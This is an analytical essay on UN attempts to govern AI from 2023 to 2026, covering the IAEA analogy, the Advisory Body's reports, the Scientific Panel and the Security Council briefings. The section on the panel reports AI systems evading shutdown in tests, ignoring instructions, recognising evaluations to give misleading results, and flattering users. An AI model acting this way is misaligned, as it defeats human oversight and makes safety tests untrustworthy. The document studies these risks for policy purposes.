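The IPCC's scientists review the published research on climate change and report what experts know and how confident they are, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The IPCC does not set standards or carry out inspections. Its reports give negotiators a common set of facts, but the negotiators still have to decide how to respond.

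The IAEA also writes safety standards, but Altman and others were thinking of its inspectors, who check whether governments keep their promises about nuclear material.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the possible jobs of an AI body in much the same way. The group included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They cited the IPCC as a precedent for a commission that would build scientific consensus, and ICAO and the IAEA as precedents for a separate organisation that would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. They also proposed an international partnership to give poorer countries access to advanced AI, and a joint laboratory for safety research, comparable to the physics centre CERN.

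Guterres wanted his entity to do nearly all of this. It would help countries make the most of AI, reduce its risks, gather expertise, support research for sustainable development, and "establish and administer internationally agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Only the last of these resembles IAEA inspection, and it would have required international agreement. Combining so many jobs would also have created difficulties. For example, governments tend to trust a scientific panel more when it cannot penalise them, and a body that both promotes and polices a technology may go easy on it. The IAEA has faced this conflict between promotion and policing since it was founded.

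### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to make sure that its help did not serve military purposes. Under its statute, the agency checks material that it supplies, and other material when states ask it to. Most of its inspections now come from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material.

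Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, then declares what nuclear material it has and where, describes the design of its facilities, and reports changes and transfers. Most of the information the agency uses comes from these declarations.

Inspectors then compare the state's reports with each facility's own records and confirm that the material is there, a process the IAEA likens to auditing a bank. They count and weigh items, measure radiation, and send samples to laboratories in Austria. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and seals. Its staff also compare buildings with the declared designs, study satellite images, and wipe surfaces for dust, because tiny traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal work that a state never declared. The agency has more than 275 inspectors for over 1,300 facilities and other locations. Every year it draws a formal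 conclusion about each state with an agreement in force and reports it to the Board of Governors, which represents 35 member states.

If inspectors find an inconsistency, the state first has a chance to explain it. *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes how inspectors then classify the problem. They treat a small mismatch as a discrepancy. If the mismatch involves a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium), they treat it as a possible anomaly and notify the Director General. Refusing access to inspectors also counts as an anomaly.

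The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement. It can call on the state to correct the violation, suspend the agency's assistance, and ask for the return of equipment and material. Its main power is to report the state to the Security Council. Under the Statute the Board "shall" do so, but the standard safeguards agreement uses "may", and Heinonen concludes that in practice the Board has discretion. Eight cases had come before the Board by 2020, including Iraq, North Korea and Libya, but also South Korea and Egypt.

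After that, the agency cannot compel anybody to act, because enforcement is up to the Council. Iran's case shows how much this depends on politics. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran again. Russia and China voted against and can veto any response, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors had been unable to enter key Iranian sites since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

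The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the Council's permanent members, face much lighter checks than the treaty's other members. They choose which civilian facilities to open to inspection, and the IAEA inspects some of them. An AI agency with the same rules would probably have been weakest in the United States and China, where the most advanced developers were.

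### Whether the analogy holds

Guterres saw some of the difficulties himself. A few minutes before he mentioned the IAEA in July, he told the Council that governing AI would be complex because powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools could move around the world "while leaving very little trace", and private companies led the field to an extent with few parallels in other strategic technologies.

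The wide availability of models is a serious problem for any agency that tries to control existing systems. The IAEA's Board can ask a state to return uranium, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. OpenAI's proposal avoided this problem by applying only to future systems above a threshold. That works as long as inspectors check a model before its developer releases it, so an AI agency would have to inspect companies during training, which is earlier and more intrusive than checking a finished product.

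Guterres's point about traces is partly right. An inspector's swab can pick up uranium dust, but copying a model onto a drive leaves nothing comparable behind. Even for nuclear material, Heinonen writes that finding secret facilities usually takes intelligence capabilities that the IAEA does not have, so it relies partly on information from governments. But training a large model is much harder to hide than copying one, because it takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

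This is why computing power is most often proposed as the equivalent of uranium. Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and few companies can make the best ones. Governments have already taken advantage of this. Ho and colleagues cite the controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to stop companies selling certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. But a few allied states imposed those controls on a rival, whereas the IAEA works with nearly every country.

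The resemblance is weaker in two respects. Most uses of advanced chips are harmless, and Ho and colleagues warn that restricting a general-purpose technology would have significant downsides. They also cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so after four years a developer could match an earlier system with a hundredth of the computation. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2050 as it is now, but an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more developers, or accept that dangerous systems would fall below it. It could still be useful for monitoring the newest systems, and perhaps for giving governments a few years' warning.

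Private ownership seems to me the least serious of the three objections, at least legally. The IAEA's agreements are with governments, which accept checks on all peaceful nuclear work in their territory, whoever carries it out. Governments could accept similar checks on AI companies. The harder problem is that the companies know far more about their systems than any government does. Jack Clark of Anthropic told the Council at the same meeting that there were no standards, or even best practices, for testing the most advanced systems for misuse and safety. Nuclear inspectors can measure kilograms of plutonium against an agreed limit, but nothing like this existed for dangerous AI in 2023.

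| Step in nuclear safeguards | Possible counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A state declares its material and facilities | A state declares large computing centres and training projects | Companies hold most of the information |
| Inspectors compare the records with the material | Auditors compare chips, electricity use and training records, and test the model | The same chips have many harmless uses, and tests are immature |
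| The agency looks for undeclared work | The agency looks for unexplained chip purchases or power use | A copied model needs far less of either |
| The Board reports a breach to the Security Council | A governing board does the same | The leading AI powers could veto a response |

A further difference, which Guterres did not mention, is the purpose of inspection. IAEA inspectors look for diversion, the secret transfer of material from peaceful work into weapons. The signatories of the extinction warnings were worried about systems that companies built openly for commercial reasons. That danger is more like a reactor accident, which falls under the IAEA's safety standards, not its safeguards. The agency applies those standards to its own operations and to projects it assists, and otherwise only where states ask it to. An AI body copied closely from the IAEA would therefore have had its strongest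 powers over, at most, part of the problem. It could have helped to catch a government secretly building AI weapons, but it would have needed new powers to catch a company making an honest mistake.

Ho and colleagues also expected that an organisation would struggle to persuade states to join and to write standards that kept up with the technology. They thought monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be especially difficult, although rival powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

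### Extraordinary measure or ordinary institution

The previous section counted a new agency as an ordinary measure, because governments would have to agree to it through their usual procedures. OpenAI's version is harder to describe that way. In 2023 a software company could normally train any model without asking permission. OpenAI wanted an international authority to inspect some companies, restrict what they released, and perhaps limit the rate of progress across the industry, citing a possible threat to human existence. Someone who judges a measure by its effect on those who must obey it could fairly call this extraordinary. The nuclear comparison supports this view, since it puts AI among the few technologies that governments have treated as a danger to everybody.

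But the IAEA came out of a compromise. After the Second World War the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would have owned or controlled the most dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. That plan was closer to an extraordinary measure than the IAEA is, and the Soviet Union rejected it. States created the IAEA a decade later. Its Statute commits it to work with "due observance of the sovereign rights of States", and it relies on agreements that each state signs.

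The disagreement is about whether "extraordinary" describes how a measure is adopted or what it does once in force. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde meant mainly the first, since they say a securitizing actor claims the right to break the normal rules. A treaty is a normal way to set rules even when its terms are strict, and states have already accepted intrusive inspections of chemical plants and reactors. By that definition, even the agency OpenAI proposed would be ordinary unless somebody tried to impose it on states that had refused it, for example through a binding Council resolution.

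Guterres's proposal was ordinary by UN standards. He asked for a body to "support" countries, left it to them to create it, and wanted a group of experts to report on the options first. He told the Council that states had a long history of setting rules, signing treaties and founding agencies when new technologies threatened to disrupt their societies and economies. Even so, Russia rejected supranational oversight of AI at the same meeting.

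### What he was asking for in November 2026

The advisory body that Guterres appointed decided against recommending an agency for the time being, and he accepted this. In remarks the United Nations published in September 2024, he fully supported its recommendations, including an exchange for technical standards and a "small AI Office" within the UN. The General Assembly's scientific panel followed, and UN India (2026) reported that its members were in place by February 2026. Of the three models he had named in 2023, states had come closest to copying the IPCC.

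At a summit in New Delhi that month, Guterres warned that without "a common baseline", regions would end up with incompatible policies and technical standards, which would raise costs and weaken safety, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). He wanted countries to align their technical baselines with guidance from the panel, which is closer to ICAO's work than to the IAEA's.

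Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage this alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. Aviation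 authorities already learn from near misses in this way.

EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for comparable evaluations and common terminology but accepted that national approaches could differ. In the same speech he mentioned AI developers' concerns about threats to humanity's existence, but he told reporters that taking such warnings seriously did not mean stopping innovation or spreading fear.

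He made a stronger remark when asked what people should take away from the summit, saying that the development of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". If governments enforced that principle, they would sometimes have to make companies stop. But he did not suggest who would judge that capacity or what would happen to a company that went too fast. Mia Mottley, the Prime Minister of Barbados, was more specific. She thought her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of buying them.

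Guterres took the same request to the Security Council the next day. He asked for common baselines for "frontier" systems (the most advanced ones), common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards those risks required. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he says that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Nuclear energy was now one example among several, and he was talking about holding companies to account, whereas under nuclear safeguards states answer to the agency.

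The proposal still included independent checks, as it had in 2023, though the reports of both speeches do not specify who would carry them out. The main obstacle was political. Two months earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States wholly opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Guterres was also due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor, whom states had not yet chosen in late November, would have to complete the framework in the year Guterres had set for it. He said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

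## What did the High-Level Advisory Body make of the warnings?

In June 2023 Guterres told reporters that expert preparation must come before any summit on AI, and on 26 October he launched the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. He had first proposed such a group in 2020, as part of a plan for digital cooperation, so it was not simply his answer to the extinction warnings. But it could examine them at length, and its terms of reference allowed it to advise on a new international agency.

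Guterres spent most of his launch speech on AI's opportunities. The UN published it as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*. He described watching a video of himself delivering a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak. He said AI could help developing countries skip outdated technologies and could rescue the UN's 2030 development targets, which were badly off course. The harms he listed included disinformation, discrimination, surveillance, fraud, and the concentration of expertise in a few companies and countries.

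Guterres mentioned the extinction warnings only in passing. "Without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", he said, it was already clear that malicious use of AI could weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy. The phrase "doomsday scenarios" sounds dismissive, though in June he had asked the world to take the scientists' warnings seriously. He may have thought the case for governing AI was strong enough without those warnings. He did say that the group was working "against the clock", but the deadline he meant was the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders due in September 2024.

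### Who sat on it

The UN first planned for up to 32 experts, according to its page *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Guterres chose 39, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Governments could nominate candidates, as could anyone else through a public call. The terms of reference required a balance of gender, age, region and expertise, and gave governments, companies, civil society and academia seats on the executive committee. Members served in a personal capacity, and donors paid for the work outside the UN's regular budget.

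Executives from Sony, OpenAI and Microsoft joined the body, along with officials from countries including Spain and Saudi Arabia and academics from the United States, Russia and Japan, according to Reuters' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023). James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, co-chaired it. Some members had ties to that spring's warnings. Yi Zeng had signed the May statement, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which issued the March letter. Others, such as Abeba Birhane, were known for work on harms AI was already causing.

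Guterres did not exclude the extinction warnings when he chose the body's members, but its terms of reference were more restrictive. They required the body to "fully respect" national, regional and industry prerogatives, which left little room for the kind of compulsory inspection that OpenAI's founders had suggested in May.

### Extinction in the two reports

The Advisory Body published an interim report on 21 December 2023. The opening pages of *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (United Nations, 2023) describe AI's "extraordinary potential for good" in science, climate policy and public health. According to the press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), the main proposal was seven functions that international governance should perform, including horizon scanning for risks.

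Seventeen researchers, mostly at Oxford and New York University, complained that the Advisory Body's members had barely mentioned extinction. Their submission, the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, points out that the members had referred to an existential threat only as something other people were concerned about, had called it possible, and had added that there was debate over whether to assess such threats at all. This wording could lead readers to doubt the threat.

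The researchers wanted the members to apply the precautionary principle, which governments had endorsed for the environment in 1992. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. The researchers proposed crisis simulations and conditional agreements in which states would decide in advance what to do if AI passed certain thresholds, possibly including coordinated pauses in development. They also asked for one of the body's expert consultations, or "deep dives", to be on existential risk.

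In spring 2024 the Advisory Body's members held sessions on education, children, agriculture, faith, gender, health, the future of work and many other subjects, including three on peace and security. None was about the warnings, at least by title. The members consulted more than 500 experts through these sessions.

The members released their final report, United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in September, and it includes the word "extinction". They wrote that some of the people they had consulted were wary of "darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction". A footnote in the executive summary links the word to the Center for AI Safety's statement, but the same sentence appears near the end of the main text without the footnote. Both times, the members contrasted this fear with the hope of boundless goods from ever-cheaper AI. They said they did not know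 which of these extremes was more likely and had therefore focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science".

This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen is a reason to investigate it, particularly for a body that could commission research. The researchers at Oxford and New York had made almost the same argument. By tying the near term to science, the members also implied that the risk of extinction was outside science, although Hinton and Bengio had signed the statement cited in the members' footnote.

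The Advisory Body's members gave other harms far more space, with a full page on children and nearly two on disinformation, loneliness and addiction. They thought compiling a complete list of AI risks was "a fool's errand" and instead asked who was vulnerable. Their long table of vulnerabilities ranges from human dignity and fair trials to financial stability and water use, but it includes neither the survival of humanity nor the loss of control over AI systems.

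This emphasis was reasonable. The members examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the declaration signed at Bletchley Park. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. A UN body that repeated the priorities of those seven would have done little for the 118, many of which were worried about having no access to AI. None of the hundred computing clusters that the members counted as most powerful was in a developing country.

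### What the experts said

A survey also supported the body's priorities. Over two weeks in May 2024, the office of Guterres's technology envoy asked 348 experts from 68 countries how concerned they were that various AI harms would become substantially worse over the next 18 months. Overall, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. They worried most about damage to the information people rely on (78 per cent), states' use of AI in war (75 per cent) and unequal control of the technology (74 per cent), followed by malicious use by criminals and terrorists (72 per cent) and discrimination (67 per cent).

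The item closest to the extinction warnings was "unintended autonomous actions", with the loss of human control over AI agents as an example. About 42 per cent of respondents were concerned or very concerned about it, which ranked it thirteenth of fourteen items, ahead of only unexpected interactions between AI systems.

These figures are weak evidence of what experts thought about extinction, because the survey did not ask about it. Someone who feared the loss of control in 2035 could also have answered that it would not get much worse by the end of 2025. The sample came from the UN's contacts and their referrals, and only 127 of the 348 reported technical experience in building AI. On a five-point scale, experts from Western states gave loss of control an average of 2.95, while those from the rest of the world gave it 3.28. This is evidence against the common assumption that worry about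 losing control of AI is a preoccupation of rich countries.

### Seven recommendations and no agency

The members made seven recommendations, all of them for voluntary cooperation.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Connection with severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | Special reports on newly emerging risks |
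| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year | Voluntary sharing of incidents that overwhelmed national agencies |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI | Common ways to measure safety |
| Capacity development network | Link training centres and share expertise and computing power | None directly |
| Global fund for AI | Pay for computing, data and testing tools in poorer countries | Some help with safety testing |
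| Global AI data framework | Set common principles for training data | None directly |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and advise the Secretary-General | Early work on risk thresholds across countries |

The Advisory Body's members considered recommending an AI agency but were "not recommending this action currently". In their consultations, they found that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

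The first of these reasons concerns the danger, but the second is about money and politics and would have applied even if the danger had been obvious. The members acknowledged this, writing that they had limited themselves to what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

The Advisory Body did not rule out a stronger institution, which it said "might become necessary" if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated". It suggested three developments that could justify starting a formal process: the prospect of somebody developing uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it said the systems of 2024 did not show. An agency might then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states were keeping their obligations, and coordinate emergency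 responses.

Besides the IAEA, the members of the advisory body cited as precedents the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, the 1975 limits on gene-splicing and the restrictions on human cloning. The signatories of the March 2023 letter had also cited human cloning, but the advisory body's members drew a milder lesson, that AI research might "one day" need such red lines.

The first threshold is so vague that many signatories of the extinction warnings would have said it had already been crossed, since they were warning about the prospect of uncontrollable AI. Nobody was responsible for deciding when any of the thresholds had been met, either. The members proposed that the scientific panel might commission research on the matter and that the dialogue could share information about incidents, but states would still decide whether to start a formal process. The members recognized this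 weakness, writing that because AI moves fast and is hard to understand, waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late.

The Advisory Body was also inconsistent about how firmly it had committed itself. It wrote in the executive summary that its calculations "may change" if the risks became more acute, but in the main text that they "will change".

### What states adopted

The members released the final report on 19 September 2024, according to a press release from the United Nations (2024). Three days later, world leaders at the Summit of the Future adopted by consensus the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, according to a set of United Nations slides also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. The final report almost certainly came too late to shape the compact, which diplomats had been negotiating for months. The interim report and the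 consultations had more time to influence it, and Guterres had said at the launch that the body's work would feed into the negotiations.

In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, which were the body's first two recommendations. They also asked Guterres for options on voluntary funding to help poorer countries build capacity. They did not commit to an agency or to any limit on what companies could develop.

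The General Assembly kept the promise in 2025 with resolution 79/325, which established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity, as the advisory body's members did. Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the May 2023 statement, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

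The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, nearly two years after the Compact. The panel had published its first assessment on 1 July so that governments could discuss it there. Some of the advisory body's other ideas were moving more slowly. In that assessment, the panel still described the global fund as a proposal by the Secretary-General.

### The panel on catastrophic harm

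The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) was more direct about severe risks than the advisory body had been. In the executive summary, the panel's members concluded that the gap between AI's fast-improving capabilities and the available methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

Some examples were about misuse, since advanced AI might let people without special training commit fraud, break into computer systems, manipulate markets or misuse biotechnology. Others were about control. The panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and reported growing evidence of agents that do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems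 were getting better at recognising when they were being tested and producing misleading results.

Laboratory tests show what a system can do under conditions researchers arranged, which may not be what it would do in ordinary use. The finding about testing is the more troubling of the two, since a good result is weak evidence of safety if the system behaved well because it recognised the evaluation. The panel added that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share.

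The panel also described a feedback loop. Developers were reportedly using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expected this to speed up progress and make loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people are hard to control. The panel reported this expectation but did not adopt it as its own finding.

The executive summary does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and the panel gave no probability for a catastrophe. In the press release the United Nations issued at the launch, Bengio, speaking for himself, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" against catastrophic harm as AI's capabilities grow. Ressa went further and said that the risks "to our species" were too high. The UN's information centre for Western Europe credits Bengio's warning to the panel, and Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks,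 warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026) also attributed the absence of any guarantee to the panel as a whole.

The sentence in the executive summary is slightly milder than those in the press release. It is more useful to a diplomat because all 40 members, including experts from the United States, China and Russia, broadly support the report, although none has to endorse every point.

Severe risk was also only one of the panel's subjects. Much of the report covers jobs, children's rights, languages that AI serves badly, and the concentration of computing power. Of the computing power in the largest known clusters, 75 per cent was in the United States. The panel found that chatbots that flatter and agree with their users had been linked to documented deaths. But loss of control, which had ranked near the bottom of the 2024 survey, was now first on the panel's list of what AI agents would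 change.

### Ordinary politics or postponement

Securitization can also be reversed when people stop treating an issue as an emergency and return it to normal politics. Wæver called this *desecuritization*, and the Copenhagen School usually preferred it. The advisory body looks like a good example, since its work on a warning about human extinction led to a panel, a dialogue and a proposal for a fund.

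Strictly speaking, only an issue that has been securitized can be desecuritized. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a range from those that governments ignore, through those they handle as ordinary public policy (politicized), to those they treat as emergencies (securitized). The extinction warnings of 2023 were incomplete securitizing moves, and governments had not answered them with emergency measures. The UN brought AI governance into ordinary policy for the many countries that had previously had no part in it, most of which had no emergency to wind down.

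The advisory body mostly postponed dealing with the threat of extinction itself. Its terms of reference had mentioned "functions, form, and timelines" for a new agency. The members supplied possible functions and three loose thresholds, but no timeline and nobody with the authority to monitor the thresholds. It is hard to blame them for declining to recommend an agency that states did not want, because the proposal would almost certainly have failed and might have led states to reject the scientific panel too. But they could easily have spent one of their 18 deep dives on the warning in their own footnote.

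By July 2026 the postponement had produced evidence from the panel that bears on at least one threshold, the prospect of uncontrollable systems. The panel also found that AI agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop". This comes close to the second threshold but doesn't meet it, since investigators may still be able to trace such an agent to the company that runs it. Advocates of an agency in 2026 could cite these findings, which came from a group the General Assembly had created.

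But the panel cannot by itself make what the Copenhagen School calls a securitizing move. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so however bad its findings, it may describe a threat to survival but someone else has to demand extraordinary measures against it. On the day of the launch, Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and "We can no longer say we did not know", according to the UN's text of his remarks, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He was urging them not to delay shared rules, which are still ordinary politics rather than extraordinary measures.

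The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before making consequential decisions but may get it too late to act. If the extinction warnings are right, the clearest proof that an AI system could be uncontrollable would be the existence of one. The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and proposes better tests, independent access to models and reporting of incidents after release. It also notes that most of the instruments governments need already exist.

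The panel's first comprehensive report on the risks is due in 2027. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework within a year, by November 2027. If governments negotiate one, they will do so while the panel is still completing its report.

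## How did AI reach the Security Council in July 2023, and what was the Council told?

The United Kingdom put AI on the Security Council's agenda, though Guterres could have brought it before the Council himself. Council members take turns holding the presidency for a month, and the United Kingdom held it in July 2023. The presiding country chairs the meetings, draws up the programme, and usually adds a few "signature events" on subjects it cares about. AI was one of three that the British planned, according to the *Overview* (2023) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work.

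### A British initiative

The Council meeting was part of a wider British campaign. In March the government published a white paper proposing that existing regulators apply five principles to AI in their own industries. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. Guterres was referring to this summit when he told reporters on 12 June that the UN would not compete with it.

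James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, told PassBlue on 27 June that he wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how countries could cooperate to make it safe (*The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, 2023). His superior, Barbara Woodward, was more dramatic when she presented the Council's July programme, saying humanity stood "on the precipice of this gigantic technological leap forward" (United Nations, *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July*). Although "precipice" suggests danger, when a reporter asked her to elaborate, she began with AI's potential to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The dangers she mentioned were unregulated autonomous weapons and AI in control of nuclear weapons.

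China also claims to have brought AI to the Council. On 17 May 2021 it organised an online meeting on emerging technologies with Kenya and Mexico, according to Security Council Report's *Arria-formula Meeting on the Impact of Emerging Technologies* (2021). Arria-formula meetings are informal and held outside the Council's official proceedings, so this one could not lead to a resolution. The participating countries did agree that the Council would have to return to the subject, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Security Council Tackles Emerging Technologies*. In July 2023 China's ambassador reminded the Council of the 2021 meeting. In 2025 the British deputy prime minister, Lammy, told the Council in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that Britain had "first brought artificial intelligence" there.

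Both claims are defensible. The Chinese meeting came first, but it was informal and covered emerging technologies in general. In 2021 and 2022 the Council held formal meetings on cybersecurity, on technology in peacekeeping, and on technology and security. The meeting on 18 July 2023 was the Council's first formal meeting on AI alone.

### What the British asked members to discuss

Four days before the meeting, Woodward sent Guterres a concept note, a short paper in which the presiding country explains the subject and suggests questions. The UN circulated it as document S/2023/528 (Woodward (2023), *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*). The British put the opportunities before the risks, citing a forecast that the market for generative AI would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032. They suggested that AI could monitor ceasefires, make mine clearance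 more accurate and help mediators consult large groups of people in local dialects. The UN refugee agency was already using AI to forecast where people would flee.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the British document. The section on risks opens with the statement that "many leading experts have warned" that more general AI, "as yet undeveloped", could "endanger humanity". The British attributed this claim to experts, as Guterres did in his opening remarks in June, and did not return to it. The "frontier risks" they then listed were biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction. They did not include people losing control of AI.

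The British asked members three similarly practical questions: how the Council could promote safe and responsible AI, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and how the Council could prevent AI from making conflicts worse. A government could answer all three fully without considering whether AI might end humanity. The British went no further in proposing action than to suggest that members take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions".

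### A briefing without a decision

In a briefing, invited speakers address the Council before its members read statements. Rule 39 of the Council's procedure lets it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, and under this rule a company executive and an academic spoke by video after Guterres. James Cleverly, the British Foreign Secretary, who was chairing the meeting, then spoke for his own country, followed by the other fourteen members. The meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes.

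The British had originally planned for different experts to brief the Council. Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023), published on 2 July, listed the expected briefers as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee. By 14 July, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had replaced them. If Hassabis had spoken, the Council would have heard from a laboratory head who had signed the extinction statement.

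The 18 July meeting produced no outcome, as the same forecast had predicted. No member put forward a draft resolution or a draft presidential statement, a non-binding text that needs the agreement of all fifteen members. The president closed the meeting after the last speaker on the list.

The Council returned to AI several times but does not seem to have adopted a text on the subject as a whole. In 2026 four countries issued a joint statement on AI in the Council. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the statement as opening the door to "future recognition of AI issues within the Council", which implies that the Council had not yet recognised them. That September members were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism after talks that were reportedly tense, partly because of its language on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council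 LIVE* (2026). That statement would at most cover terrorists' use of AI.

### Jack Clark on misuse and corporate power

Clark's main point was that governments "cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors", in the words of the UN Security Council record. Ten years earlier, he said, DeepMind had taught an AI system to play old computer games such as Pong. By 2023, developers had used the same techniques to build systems that beat military pilots in simulated combat, stabilised the plasma in fusion reactors and designed parts of computer chips. Companies had the computers, data and money for this work, and he expected them to keep deciding its direction.

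He thought AI's potential for misuse and its unpredictability threatened peace, security and global stability. A system that helps people understand biology might also help them make biological weapons. He compared AI developers to people "building engines without understanding the science of combustion". Users find abilities in a system that its developers never anticipated, and a system may show problems after release that nobody noticed in the laboratory. He thought the situation was more fragile because so few companies were in charge.

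Clark then asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of human labour that anyone can buy and sell at the speed of a computer, and that keeps getting cheaper and more capable. Whoever sells a substitute for human labour gains political influence, and only companies were in a position to sell this one. In a preface to his text of the speech, *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), he wrote that many people working on AI safety put it ahead of the concentration of power. He thought that a world that solved AI safety but ignored the concentration of power might become too unstable to benefit, and he recognised that some people found this view controversial.

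Clark's request was small compared with this diagnosis. He wanted governments to invest in ways of testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities and flaws, much as employers test people for critical jobs in the emergency services or the military. He warned that any failed approach to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas" that nobody had backed with measurements. Guterres had welcomed calls for a new UN body a few minutes earlier, but Clark had written his warning in advance, so it was not a reply. Still, a new agency would probably not have met Clark's standard in 2023, because by his own account nobody had agreed how to evaluate the most advanced systems.

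Clark did not make a securitizing move, because he described threats to peace and stability rather than to human survival, and he proposed research and regulation. He never used the words "extinction" or "existential". His most radical statement was that governments should make powerful AI "a shared endeavour across all parts of society". This might have meant publicly run laboratories, but he elaborated only on testing.

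### Yi Zeng on extinction

Zeng told the Council, as his own view, that near-term and long-term AI both "carry a risk of causing human extinction", according to the UN's English record. *AI for the good of international peace and security* (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023), the version he published afterwards, makes the claim slightly more strongly and also refers to AI "replacing" humankind.

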